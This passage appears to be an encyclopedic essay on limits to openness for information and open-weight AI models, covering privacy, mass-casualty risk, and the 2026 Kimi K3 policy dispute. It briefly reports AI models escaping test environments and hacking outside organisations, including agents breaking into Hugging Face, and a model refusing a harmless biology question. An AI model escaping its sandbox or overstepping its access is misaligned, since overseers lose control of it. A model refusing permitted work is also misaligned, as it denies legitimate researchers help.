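# Limits of openness for dual-use AI models and information: the privacy and mass-casualty exceptions

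## Open information, open AI models and the origin of the two exceptions

Openness is the practice of publishing information, data or software so that anyone can obtain, copy and use it without asking. Scientists, programmers and campaigners for transparent government have defended it for decades. The argument now extends to artificial intelligence, where some developers publish their models and others keep them private. Most people who favour openness still make two exceptions, one for private information about individuals and one for knowledge or tools that could help someone kill large numbers of people. The second exception is hard to define because so much of science and software is dual-use, meaning useful for both beneficial and seriously harmful purposes.

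### What there is to open

A single fact is the smallest thing anyone can make open. UNESCO's Recommendation on Open Science (2021) lists larger things, such as scientific papers, research data, teaching materials, software and hardware designs. A paper reports a result, and its dataset lets a reader check that result or find another. Code goes further, because recipients can run it on their own machines to do the work.

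An AI model adds one more item to the list, its weights. A model turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output through a long calculation, and the weights are the numbers in that calculation. During training, software sets them by working through a huge number of examples (for a large language model, trillions of fragments of text) and repeatedly adjusting the numbers to improve the outputs. NTIA, the telecommunications agency of the US Department of Commerce, explained in a 2024 report on models with widely available weights that these numbers store what the model has learned.

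The weights are stored in a file that is easy to copy. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which take up about 810 gigabytes of memory at two bytes each, according to *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025). Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but anyone who downloads its weights gets the result for roughly the price of the disk space.

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on chosen data to change what it does. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on medical notes, or a university might adapt one to a language that the developer neglected. Fine-tuning needs far less data and computing power than training from scratch. A safeguard is a measure that stops a model from giving harmful help. Developers train models to refuse certain requests, filter out harmful inputs and outputs, and monitor how customers use the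 service.

### From closed to fully open

Release is a matter of degree. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the evidence by more than 100 experts, sets out seven steps. The table uses these steps, and the example in its bottom row comes from *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (2026).

| Step | What an outsider can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
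| Fully closed | Nothing; only the developer uses the model | Google's Flamingo |
| Hosted access | Use the model through one app or website | Midjourney v7 |
| Access through an API (a channel for requests from other software) | Build the model into other products | Anthropic's Claude 4 |
| Fine-tuning through an API | Adapt the model on the developer's machines | OpenAI's GPT-5 |
| Open-weight | Download the weights, run them and change them | DeepSeek's R1 |
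| Weights, data and code under a restrictive licence | Study and rebuild the model, within limits on use | BigScience's BLOOM |
| Fully open | The same, with no limits on use | Ai2's OLMo |

The important break comes between the fourth step and the fifth. Above it the developer keeps the weights, and the model is closed, however many people use it. Below it anyone can download them, and the model is open-weight, whether or not the developer also publishes the training data and code. Most of the models that journalists and companies call "open source" belong on the fifth step: their developers hand over the weights and keep back the data and the training code. (The formal definition of open-source AI asks for more than weights, though for less than the complete training data.)

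Some arrangements are not on the ladder. Under managed access, a developer gives the weights or the data only to identified users, such as vetted researchers, who meet set conditions. In a staged release, the developer widens access in steps and checks for problems at each step before taking the next.

### What changes when the weights are out

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) lists five properties that distinguish open-weight models, drawn from earlier work by Sayash Kapoor and colleagues. More people have access to the models, and users can customise them more deeply and run and adapt them on their own machines. Developers cannot withdraw access, and they cannot monitor and moderate use. Nearly every argument for or against open models starts from at least one of these properties.

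When a developer trains a model to refuse certain requests, the refusals are part of the weights that users download, but customising the model through further training can weaken or undo them, even by accident. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), a document from the Chinese safety organisation Concordia AI and the model developer Z.AI, cites research in which fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets eroded a model's safeguards. Filters are weaker still, because they run alongside the model and anyone who runs it themselves can leave them off. Users can also get round a closed model's refusals by rewording their requests, and some can fine-tune it through an API, but the developer can respond by patching the model or closing the account.

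Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's machines, so the provider can spot a pattern of abuse and cut off the user. A downloaded model sends nothing back, so the provider can't monitor how it is used. Many users choose open-weight models for this reason. A clinic or a bank, for example, can use one to process confidential records without showing them to any outside company. Open weights can therefore protect privacy, even though the open release of data often threatens it.

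A developer can open a closed model at any time but cannot undo the release, an asymmetry that Tse and colleagues treat as a defining feature of the subject. Hosting sites such as Hugging Face and GitHub can take a model down, which will deter casual users but will not reach copies that people have already saved or shared. The French company Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7b over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central point at which anyone could stop the distribution. A developer can also publish a corrected version of an open model but cannot make anyone install it.

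Not everyone who can download an open model can run it. Solaiman and colleagues distinguish release (whether a component is available) from access (whether a given person can do anything with it). They estimate that the processors needed to run Llama 3.1 405B cost at least $200,000 at early-2025 prices, excluding servers, while small models derived from DeepSeek's R1 could run on a personal computer. People who cannot afford the hardware can rent it from a cloud company, but their use then involves a third party. NTIA observed that large, heavily used models are the most likely to depend on commercial data centres, and that this affects how well legal tools such as takedown requests will work. The loss of control is therefore most complete for small models. For the largest ones, Tse and colleagues expect the danger to come mainly from well-resourced actors.

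This matters mainly because open-weight models are capable. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that they were less than a year behind the leading closed models on prominent benchmarks.

### How privacy became an exception

The best-known slogan of the openness movement, "All information should be free," had no exceptions. It was one of the unwritten rules of early computer hackers that Steven Levy, an American journalist, recorded in *Hackers, Heroes of the Computer Revolution* (1984). "Hacker" here means an inventive programmer, with no suggestion of crime. The first hackers Levy described were a dozen or so young men at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who, in the late 1950s, spent their nights at a computer called the TX-0.

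The belief had a practical basis, since nobody can fix or improve a thing without knowing how it works. The TX-0 came with almost no software, so the hackers wrote their own tools and kept them on paper tape in a drawer by the console, where anyone could take one, use it and improve it. That saved everybody from writing the same program again. Levy adds that the hackers sometimes accepted the belief "unconditionally". This would have seemed safe because they were thinking mainly of computer programs, and sharing a routine for printing decimal numbers doesn't expose anyone's secrets or get anyone killed.

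Another rule on Levy's list was to mistrust authority and promote decentralisation. This is hard to reconcile with any exception, because someone has to decide what the exception covers.

The privacy exception entered the code in Germany, through a hackers' association called the Chaos Computer Club. The club's statement of principles, *Hacker Ethics*, repeats Levy's rules, including "All information should be free," and adds two from the 1980s. One is not to litter other people's data, and the other is "Make public data available, protect private data." By then hackers could reach other people's systems over networks, and some had offered their skills to the KGB, the Soviet security service. Intense discussions followed in the club. Its page notes that secret services see freedom of information somewhat differently. Members were also coming to see break-ins as counterproductive.

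The KGB affair seems to have prompted a general rethink rather than directly produced the privacy rule. The club's stated reasons for the rule are to protect the privacy of the individual and to strengthen the freedom of information that concerns the public. The rethink led to a distinction by subject matter, which does not address weapons but holds that information about public affairs should be open and information about private persons should not.

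Advocates of open government data drew much the same distinction. In December 2007 thirty of them, including the publisher Tim O'Reilly, the law professor Lawrence Lessig and the programmer Aaron Swartz, met in Sebastopol, California, and wrote *The 8 Principles of Open Government Data* (2007). The first principle is that governments should make all public data available, with public data defined as data "not subject to valid privacy, security or privilege limitations" (privilege is legal confidentiality, such as a lawyer owes a client). The exceptions are thus part of the definition, and what governments should release depends largely on which limitations count as valid. The group deliberately didn't specify which data should be public, but it asked that a court or administrative tribunal have the power to review whether an agency had applied the principles properly.

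European research policy takes a similar position. The current text of the European Union (2025) regulation on Horizon Europe, a research programme with a budget of about €86 billion for 2021 to 2027, calls for open access to research data on the principle "as open as possible, as closed as necessary". Separate articles require funded projects to respect the right to privacy and to follow rules on security and classified information. In practice, openness is the default and researchers must justify any departure from it in a written data management plan. REA's *Open science in Horizon Europe*, guidance from the agency that runs much of the programme, lists privacy, data protection and security as grounds for restricting access, but also trade secrets, intellectual property, commercial exploitation and the Union's competitive interests.

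UNESCO's list of exceptions is longer still. It allows restrictions only where they are proportionate and justified, on grounds that include national security, privacy, public order, intellectual property, secret indigenous knowledge and the protection of endangered species. Where information cannot be fully open, an institution may share it with particular users under defined conditions. The 2007 principles do not allow this for public data, which must be available to everyone without registration.

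A position with only two exceptions is radical compared with these official lists. It rejects commercial secrecy and most of what governments count as "security" as reasons to withhold information, and keeps only privacy and the narrow security exception for mass-casualty risks.

### Terrible knowledge

That narrow piece has a different history, which begins with the atomic bomb. In *Some Information Is Too Dangerous to Be on the Internet*, the philosopher Müller (2006) wants "dangerous information" recognised as a category of its own, and presents the founding dispute as one between two physicists. Edward Teller, later famous for the hydrogen bomb, held that there is "no case where ignorance should be preferred to knowledge", least of all when the knowledge is terrible. Müller sides with Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs and thought that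 information about nuclear weapons should spread as little as possible, even if what was already known could not be made secret again.

This contrast between Teller and Oppenheimer states the two positions very well, but it is less reliable as history. Müller places both views just after the invention of the bomb, whereas the quotation site WIST (2021) traces Teller's sentence to a 1994 interview in which he was looking back on the hydrogen bomb debate. Oppenheimer also appears as a more reluctant supporter of secrecy in two reviews of *Restricted Data*, Alex Wellerstein's history of American nuclear secrecy. According to Physics World, Oppenheimer and Niels Bohr were among many bomb physicists who saw the wartime secrecy as contrary to the ideals of science, and even Teller had doubts about limiting free exchange. Physics Today's *The conundrums of atomic secrecy* describes Oppenheimer arguing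 after the war for a system of control that focused more on nuclear materials than on knowledge.

If a weapon needs a scarce physical ingredient, a government can guard the ingredient and leave much of the science open. The case for guarding the knowledge itself is strongest when an attacker mainly lacks that knowledge or a tool that supplies it.

The privacy exception excludes private information about individuals from openness, and the mass-casualty exception excludes anything that would substantially help someone kill large numbers of people.

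## The case for openness with two narrow exceptions

Supporters of this position presume that information should be free, and they let only privacy and the danger of mass killing outweigh that presumption. In a 2006 paper in which he sided with Oppenheimer, Müller explains unusually clearly why a rule about dangerous knowledge needs a different basis from a rule about private knowledge. He also accepts other limits on information, including copyright and libel law.

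### Limits that someone can waive

Müller first separates the spread of information from its use. Some information does harm merely by reaching the wrong person. For example, someone who reads a stolen diary wrongs its owner even if there are no further consequences. Other information, such as the design of a patented machine, is open for anyone to know but not for everyone to use.

He sorts the familiar limits into five groups: secrets (personal and commercial), defamatory claims, certain lies such as fraud, material that might corrupt minors, and information that somebody owns. Each limit protects a right of particular people, usually the subject or owner of the information. If they consent, the limit no longer applies, so a patient can publish her own medical history and an inventor can let everyone use a patent. The state decides on behalf of minors. Other needs can also outweigh these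 rights, as when the police override someone's privacy to investigate a crime.

"Dangerous information", the category that Müller wants to add, works differently. His argument has four steps:

1. There could be information that it would be wrong for anyone to use, whatever they were trying to achieve. His example is a way to kill all life on Earth at a stroke.
2. Since nobody should use it, spreading it needs some other justification.
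3. The only other justification he can see is the general principle that information should be free, which is the principle in dispute.
4. Spreading it is therefore wrong for everybody.

Nobody can waive this limit by consenting, because it does not protect any particular person's right. Using the method would be just as wrong even if its inventor were happy to publish it.

Müller admits that he has no argument for a reader who values freedom of information above whatever using the information would destroy, though few people hold that view. A bigger difficulty is that the four steps cover only information with no legitimate use, and real knowledge of weapons usually has some. Müller asks whether there would not have been a duty to poison Hitler if that had been the only way to remove him and save many innocent lives. He therefore falls back on the weaker claim that justified uses of such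 knowledge are so rare that we must restrict its spread anyway. This is plausible, but it depends on weighing rare benefits against terrible harms rather than on forbidding something that is always wrong, and someone who weighs them differently will draw the line elsewhere.

Müller's own exception covers more than mass killing. One of his examples is a pair of articles in the German periodical *Radikal* on sabotaging railway lines. In 2002 the national railway operator persuaded three search engines to remove links to them, and it won Dutch court cases against two internet providers. Such sabotage could kill people, but hardly on the scale of an atomic bomb, so a strict mass-casualty exception might well not cover the articles. Müller is more permissive than many governments about political speech. He would let Al Qaeda run a website to defend its views, as long as it did not publish bomb-making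 instructions.

### Knowledge for a few experts

Müller opposes destroying dangerous knowledge. It may turn out to have a good use, as he has already conceded, and defenders such as doctors who treat poisoning and bomb disposal technicians need it in the meantime. No restriction can guarantee that an attacker will never use a technique, so a few specialists should know as much about it as possible. These specialists would also make the most dangerous attackers, so Müller wants someone to control how they use their knowledge.

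The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches AI model GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* describes an example of managed access from April 2026. OpenAI offered the model, which is for biology and drug discovery, only to qualified customers, and said it was working with firms including Amgen and Moderna. A developer who publishes a model's weights can no longer choose who uses it.

Müller thinks software makes the restriction more urgent because a program lets people use a technique they do not understand. The security writer Bruce Schneier calls this "technique propagation". A few specialists who can cheat a coin-operated phone are a minor nuisance, but a downloadable program that gives every mobile phone free calls is a serious problem. Müller thinks nuclear weapons have stayed scarce more because they require high-tech equipment and raw materials than because people lack information. If people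 could copy the weapons like software, he writes, a terrorist group would already have used one. He was writing long before anyone could download a capable AI model, but a model that can coach a beginner through a difficult procedure is more like the phone program than like a journal article.

### Hazards in true information

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) gave the wider subject its standard vocabulary. It defines an information hazard as a risk that arises from spreading, or possibly spreading, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. This definition is broad enough to cover both the blueprint of a thermonuclear bomb and a review that gives away the end of a film.

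Three of Bostrom's types of information hazard concern the form the information takes. A data hazard lies in specifics, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard needs no detail, since merely learning that a fission bomb is possible can set a capable team to work. An attention hazard comes from highlighting information that is already public, which helps an attacker pick the most potent of countless options. Attention hazards make an exception awkward to write down, because attackers would learn where to look from a precise list of forbidden topics. Suppression can also draw attention to what it is meant to hide. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

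Privacy enters Bostrom's argument mainly through what he calls information infrastructure misuse, in which a system works as its designers intended but still serves a harmful purpose. A government might build a database of its citizens with good intentions and leave it to a worse successor. Bostrom imagines a twenty-first-century Stalin searching through old emails and search queries, written before his rise to power by people who had no reason to be careful. Private information can therefore do more than embarrass people, because it gives whoever holds it power over them.

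Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to do nothing, because the benefits of information may far outweigh its harms, and he warns that restrictions have often served special interests. He does not defend the two exceptions, and he suggests that the strongest reason to allow no exceptions may be that each convenient one weakens the norm of truthfulness. Anyone who defends the two exceptions therefore needs a way to pick out the few hazards that justify a restriction.

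### Five criteria and six cases

The literature supports five criteria, though no single author combines them in this way. The first is the scale of the harm. *Forbidden knowledge in machine learning* (Hagendorff, 2019) ranks harms from those that affect individuals to those that affect whole societies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which governs the company's own models, counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

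The next consideration is irreversibility, meaning that people cannot recover from the harm. OpenAI gives priority to harms that are "instantaneous or irremediable", and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, gives nearly the same reason for singling out certain risks in its *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025). Almost any open release is irreversible in another sense, because nobody can recall the copies, but that applies to harmless information as much as to dangerous information.

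The third criterion, drawn from Müller's discussion of consent, is whether the people harmed agreed to the risk. Readers of a mountaineering guide, for example, may die climbing, but they chose to take that risk.

The fourth is the lack of an adequate defence. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask whether publishing a piece of research helps attackers more than defenders. Publishing software flaws often helps defenders more, because programmers can usually write a patch within weeks and send it out automatically. Publishing research on some viruses does not, because there may be no vaccine to develop (they give HIV as an example). Flaws in locks can also be hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the whole system.

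The last criterion is that general access brings the public little benefit beyond what access for experts alone would bring. Experts can produce many of the benefits on everyone's behalf. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately leave the wider benefits of science out of their framework, and they warn that these could justify publication even where it helps attackers more than defenders.

There is less agreement on whether it matters that the knowledge is already available. OpenAI tracks a danger only if it is "net new", meaning that nobody could cause it in the same way with the tools of 2021. Shevlane and Dafoe agree that a publication matters less if attackers could have made the discovery themselves. But they reject the excuse that another researcher will soon publish the same thing. They want each researcher to ask what decision they would want the whole field to make.

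| Case | Scale of harm | Reversible? | Consent of those at risk | Defence | Public benefit of general access | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical record | One person | No | None, unless the patient agrees | None once others have read it | Small | Withhold |
| Minister's expenses | One person's reputation | Partly | Partial: the minister chose public office | The minister can reply | Large | Publish |
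| Data linking viral genes to transmissibility | Possibly millions of deaths | No | None | Weak for some viruses | Usually small, but large in an outbreak | Withhold, with doubts |
| Software flaw | From one website to vital services | Usually | None | Usually a patch | Large once a patch exists | Usually publish after the patch |
| Propaganda | Uncertain, sometimes very large | Sometimes | None from the people it attacks | Counter-argument | Large, as part of free debate | Publish |
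| Facial recognition tool | One person or a whole population | Rarely | None | Weak | Mixed | Unclear |

An item does not have to meet all five criteria to be withheld. Nearly everyone would withhold the medical record, even though releasing it would harm only one person, because the patient has a right to it and the public has little use for it. The mass-casualty exception depends much more on the scale of the harm and the lack of a defence.

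Propaganda might belong among the exceptions on scale alone, but a censor would need a simple, generally accepted method for telling good ideologies from bad, and Bostrom notes that nobody has one. He observes that twentieth-century history gives ample evidence of how dangerous bad ideologies can be, but also that the ideology of the American civil rights movement helped push back racial discrimination. Müller opposes censorship as long as the harm is uncertain, and OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* leaves persuasion to other policies.

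Viral data that should be withheld before an outbreak can need to be shared once one begins, and a fixed list of forbidden material would not allow for that change. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* proposes five tiers of control, called biosecurity data levels. The proposal would keep most biological data open and protect only a narrow band that materially increases the potential for misuse, according to Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026). *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia blog post, praises the proposal and considers how it would have applied in the early months of the pandemic. Much of the early research data might have fallen into restricted tiers, including studies of how mutations in the virus's spike protein affected its entry into cells and its escape from antibodies. Many laboratories wanted such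 results quickly.

A single software flaw is easier to judge than a tool that finds thousands of them. OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (August 2026) that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a forthcoming model. Under its framework, "critical" includes the ability to develop working attacks on many well-defended systems without human help. Patches may not keep up with such attacks, and people disagree about whether tools with this ability belong in the mass-casualty exception.

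The facial recognition tool falls between the two exceptions, because its code need not contain anyone's secrets and it does not kill anyone. Hagendorff distinguishes the knowledge that a machine-learning system produces, such as a guess about someone's intimate traits, from knowledge of how to build the system. One of his examples is Michal Kosinski and Yilun Wang's software for inferring people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. A privacy exception clearly covers the guess, but it may not cover the software. Bostrom lists automated face recognition among technologies that could, at worst, help to create permanent totalitarian states, which would be a harm on the largest scale. Someone who wants to withhold the tool has to extend the privacy exception to anything that generates private information, which means the exception is no longer very narrow.

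### Open models, with a line at biology

V. Anantha Nageswaran, the chief economic adviser to India's government, applied this kind of reasoning to AI models in 2026, writing in a personal capacity for the Indian newspaper Mint. He began with Kimi K3, an open-weight model that a Chinese company released that July and that, by his account, matched the best American models on many tasks. He thinks such models are mostly good news because they give small firms, universities and hospitals tools that until recently only a few rich laboratories had.

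He opposes a ban for three reasons. It would come too late for models people have already copied across the world. It would punish students, researchers and start-ups, who also find flaws and build protections, without stopping the wrongdoer who already has a copy. And it would hand power back to a few large companies and their governments. For most harms he prefers defence, through better security, faster fixes and rules that deter wrongdoers.

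He makes an exception for biology. Defenders can block, catch and patch against a computer virus, he argues, but nobody can do the same with a biological virus once it is loose. Society can deal with the damage from most harms afterwards, but an engineered pandemic may leave no "afterwards worth speaking of".

Nageswaran then considers the objection that if it is too late to recall the models already released, it is also too late for biology. He replies that people were never really protected by secrecy, since most of the relevant knowledge was already in books and papers, but by the years of training, practical skill, and trial and error needed to use it. A capable model can give a novice the guidance a mentor would, and each new one makes the work a little easier. Governments cannot recall past releases, but they can still slow the most dangerous future ones and set conditions for them.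 He wants the rule to be global, like the treaty ban on biological weapons, because a release by any laboratory endangers everyone.

The reply is good, but it weakens his first reason against a ban. If future releases matter in biology despite all the existing copies, they matter for other harms too, so he can't single out biology by saying it is too late to prevent the others. His case for treating biology differently therefore depends on his claim about recovery. That claim is too broad as he states it, because vaccines and treatments do stop some viruses. Shevlane and Dafoe make the point only about viruses that are hard to prepare for. Still, he seems broadly right that a pandemic is harder to reverse than most cyberattacks.

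Nageswaran also argues that a would-be attacker still needs materials, equipment and a laboratory, a barrier that no model can remove by itself. He expects automated laboratories to erode this protection. The Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, similarly judges that physical bottlenecks still matter but are weakening.

Meta, for years the most prominent American publisher of open weights, took a similar position. In 2025, TechRadar's *Meta reveals what kinds of AI even it would think too risky* quoted Meta as calling open-source AI "essential" and reported that it had named cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons as areas of critical risk. The current version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* adds loss of control over AI systems to these areas and still presents openness as a source of transparency and trust. *Life After Llama* reports that Meta has kept its Muse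 Spark model proprietary. A company can thus support open models in principle, with only a few exceptions, and still keep a particular model closed.

### Openness for others, privacy for oneself

Critics sometimes call the position hypocritical. Müller himself complains about people who demand total freedom of information from others but privacy for themselves. The Chaos Computer Club is easy to criticize this way, because its rules on free information and private data conflict if taken literally.

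The usual reply is that the rule depends on what the information concerns and applies to everyone equally. Medical records are private, whether they belong to a campaigner or a minister. The minister's expenses are public because they come from public money, and the campaigner's would be too if she were spending public money. The Chaos Computer Club's two aims, personal privacy and public access, support each other if the underlying worry is power, because citizens need to see what the state is doing and need some protection from what it can find out about them.

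This answers the charge of hypocrisy, but it means giving up the unqualified slogan, and it does not settle every case. A minister's illness is private until it affects the minister's ability to govern, and people will disagree about when that is. The conflict is sharper for AI training data. Researchers may want a developer to publish everything a model learned from so that outsiders can check it, but the dataset may include personal details of people who never agreed to publication. Someone who sincerely holds both principles may still have to choose between them for that dataset.

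### Good uses for dangerous knowledge

The other common objection is that almost any knowledge has some good use, so an exception for dangerous knowledge must either cover nothing or do real damage. Müller accepts the premise. He quotes Schneier as disliking tools that have only bad uses, and remarks that it takes little imagination to find a good use for almost anything. But he would give the knowledge to the people who can use it well. On this view, good uses are a reason to keep the knowledge and share it among specialists, but general access needs a further argument.

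That works best when the specialists are few and easy to identify, and when the dangerous part separates cleanly from the rest, which in biology it often does not. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) concludes that nobody can identify in advance specific data points whose removal would stop an AI system from predicting, say, how a virus might become more virulent, but still let it predict that a virus used to deliver a vaccine is harmless. The main option is to leave out large amounts of data. The band of restricted data that Axios describes may be narrow compared with all of biology, but restricting it may still block useful research.

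A small test from September 2026 shows how a badly placed restriction can block useful information. bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a post on a researcher's blog, put one question to several models about a laboratory method used in diagnosing infections. Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model from Anthropic, refused on biosecurity grounds, while the older Claude Opus 5 and four leading open-weight models answered. Joshua Quick, the molecular biologist who wrote the question, graded the answers. He gave the best two, both from open-weight models, 85%, and Opus 5's answer 75%. One question and one judge cannot show how common such refusals are. But the post also recalls a week in which an Opus model refused to explain basic terms in genetics yet freely discussed the genomes of dangerous viruses, so the filter both blocked harmless questions and allowed riskier ones.

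Quick is the sort of specialist Müller wanted to keep informed. Vetting users in advance would help people like him, but it takes time, and it probably suits a large drug company better than a small laboratory or a scientist in a country where the developer has no staff. Bostrom's warning about special interests applies here too, because people who already have access gain status and influence by keeping others out. The objection does not defeat the mass-casualty exception, but it is a strong reason to keep the exception narrow and to count the exclusion of researchers among its harms.

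## The case against restricting open models

Most people lose nothing when a government keeps a weapon design secret, because they had no use for it. But the AI model weights that might help someone grow a pathogen can also be used to translate letters, write software and explain blood tests, and a rule that keeps the weights from the public withholds those uses too. Someone can therefore accept secrecy about weapon designs and still object to restricting a whole model in the same way.

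### Kimi K3 and the industry letter

The best-known statement of this case came out of a trade dispute. On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, unveiled Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights, according to iProUP's *Vitalik Buterin advierte que la IA ultra regulada podría profundizar la desigualdad*. Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's model Fable, which means training Kimi on Fable's outputs. Senior officials then discussed sanctions, a trade blacklist and a ban on American cloud companies doing business with Chinese makers of open models, according to New York Times reporting summarised in The Decoder's *Silicon Valley’s rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans*. They also considered milder steps, such as limits on government purchases and official security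 warnings, according to ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026).

The industry replied on 24 July with an open letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), which Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, shared in his first post on X. By 3 August more than 270 companies and organisations had signed, including Amazon, Google, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation. OpenAI signed late (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive wrote in *Our position on open-weights models* that protectionist bans would not address his most serious security concerns. The letter mentions neither China nor Moonshot (Shepard, *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, 2026).

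They concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", since developers lose control of the weights at release and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But the only misuse they discuss is cyberattack, where they want defenders to have models as capable as the attackers'. They never mention biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, which is a serious gap because most supporters of openness make an exception for those dangers.

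The signatories ask policymakers for four main things:

- more computing power for start-ups and researchers
- investment in shared datasets, tools and evaluation methods
- no "premature restrictions" on open models
- rules on distillation that target theft and leave the ordinary technique alone.

Many of the letter's signers had money at stake. Nvidia sells more chips if more companies run their own models, and Microsoft and Google sell access to open models through their cloud services. On the other side, OpenAI and Anthropic were privately lobbying for limits on Chinese models, even though OpenAI had signed the letter, according to The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions*. Both sides stood to profit, so their motives are a poor guide to who is right.

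The administration backed off, at least for a while. On 4 August it told leading American developers that open-weight models would be exempt from its new voluntary safety tests, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. As of mid-October it had still not put the Chinese developers on its trade blacklist, according to Zhou's *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (2026).

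### Why leave the models open?

**Authorities can target acts and materials without restricting the model.** An attacker still needs the materials and the laboratory that Nageswaran described. Companies that make DNA to order, for example, can check orders against known pathogens. Zvi's *AI #196* mentions that the United States adopted a national policy on such screening in late 2026. The law can also deter people by holding them liable for the harm they do with a model.

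Liability works much better against fraud than against mass murder. A lawsuit does not deter an attacker who expects to die, and no court could compensate a million families. For the worst attacks, this argument relies mainly on control of materials, which a single careless supplier can undermine. According to *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, the expected death toll from open models that gave strong help with biological weapons would be high without better biological defences, though DNA screening could reduce it.

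**Closed models fail too.** In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the hosting site Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that summer that some of their models had escaped from test environments and hacked outside organisations. Someone could also steal a closed model's weights and would then have everything an open release would have provided.

The risk of theft means that closed models aren't necessarily safe, but it doesn't show that open models are equally safe. Developers can reduce the risk of theft, whereas an open release guarantees that anyone can get the weights.

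**Nobody can recall models that have already been released.** This was Nageswaran's first reason against a ban. An American ban also would not bind a laboratory in Beijing. Saxe (2026), in *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, adds that attackers are unlikely to rely on closed models, because dedicated teams watch for abuse and block it. According to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), open models trail closed ones by about four months on average, so a skill that only closed models have in September may well be free to download by January.

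Nageswaran's own exception for biology showed, though, that the argument is strong against banning Kimi K3 now that people have it, but much weaker against setting conditions for its successors.

**A ban on open models would hurt honest users.** According to Business Standard's *Meta launches new AI model as Zuckerberg champions open-weight push*, Hugging Face had to use a Chinese open-weight model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because closed models restrict cybersecurity work. Mozilla cites a New Zealand broadcaster that is building speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers who use a phone to diagnose diseased cassava leaves where there is no signal. Neither project needs anything close to the most capable model, though, so a rule limited to the most capable models could leave both unaffected.

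**Restriction concentrates power.** If only a few companies may hold the best models, those companies, or a government that controls them, decide what everyone else can do with the models. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander, a blogger who is neutral about open models, compares a person who owns an AI outright through open weights to a free farmer who owns his land. Everyone else rents an AI from a company that can change the terms.

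Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued in a 14-page essay on 10 August 2026 that no AI can serve everybody's values at once because people's values conflict, so a single superintelligence would have to favour some people over others. He would rather "distribute it widely", as CNN's *Meta just picked a side in a big debate over the future* (2026) quotes him. Meta released a small open-weight model, Muse Glimmer, that day and said it also planned to publish the weights of its most advanced model, Muse Spark 1.2.

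Open weights spread some power by protecting users from being cut off, which matters a lot to a hospital or a small country. They do less to help anyone catch up with the leading companies because, as Alexander notes, people who download a model can use it but cannot improve it the way a frontier laboratory could. The public also depends on companies continuing to publish their weights. Meta switched to closed models after its Llama 4 disappointed users in 2025, then returned to open ones.

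Even so, this seems the most important of the five arguments. The others are mostly that restriction would have drawbacks or would not work. This one concerns a harm comparable in size to a mass-casualty attack, since a permanent dictatorship equipped with AI could also ruin or end millions of lives. Anyone who takes both dangers seriously has to compare them, with little evidence to go on.

### Liberty and competition

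People who make these arguments disagree about the mass-casualty exception. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank in Washington, barely considers it. Cato thinks the greater risk "right now" is that the government will favour one kind of model and so damage innovation and liberty. It says closed models suit customers who want something ready to use, while open ones suit those who want low cost or the freedom to experiment, and gives the example of the actor Ben Affleck, who used open-weight models with his own data on a film. It accepts that questions about cybersecurity and about Chinese models in some infrastructure are fair, but wants policymakers to ask them about AI in general.

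Cato also cites the attack on Hugging Face as a case where an open model's flexibility helped the defenders. It wrongly names Anthropic's Claude as the attacker, but the mistake doesn't affect the point. Cato reports that by January 2026 open models had reached more than 90% of closed models' performance, which it counts as good for users. That progress complicates its case, because it would also bring any dangerous skill to open models sooner.

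Some opponents of restrictions go further. argmin's *Public Intelligence*, a blog post that welcomed the industry letter, calls for American investment in models with open code and training data as well as open weights. It also argues that a ban on Chinese models would have benefited only Anthropic and OpenAI.

Neither Cato nor the letter's signatories say that instructions for mass killing should be public. They oppose restricting weights, at least on present evidence, but don't dispute the mass-casualty exception in other areas. Their case is weakest on what evidence would justify restrictions. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That is sensible for fraud, where the first few cases show how to protect later victims, but the first demonstrated harm from an engineered pandemic could be the catastrophe itself. The signatories could have asked for demonstrated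 *capability* instead, which a developer can test for before anyone dies, but their letter contains no such standard.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

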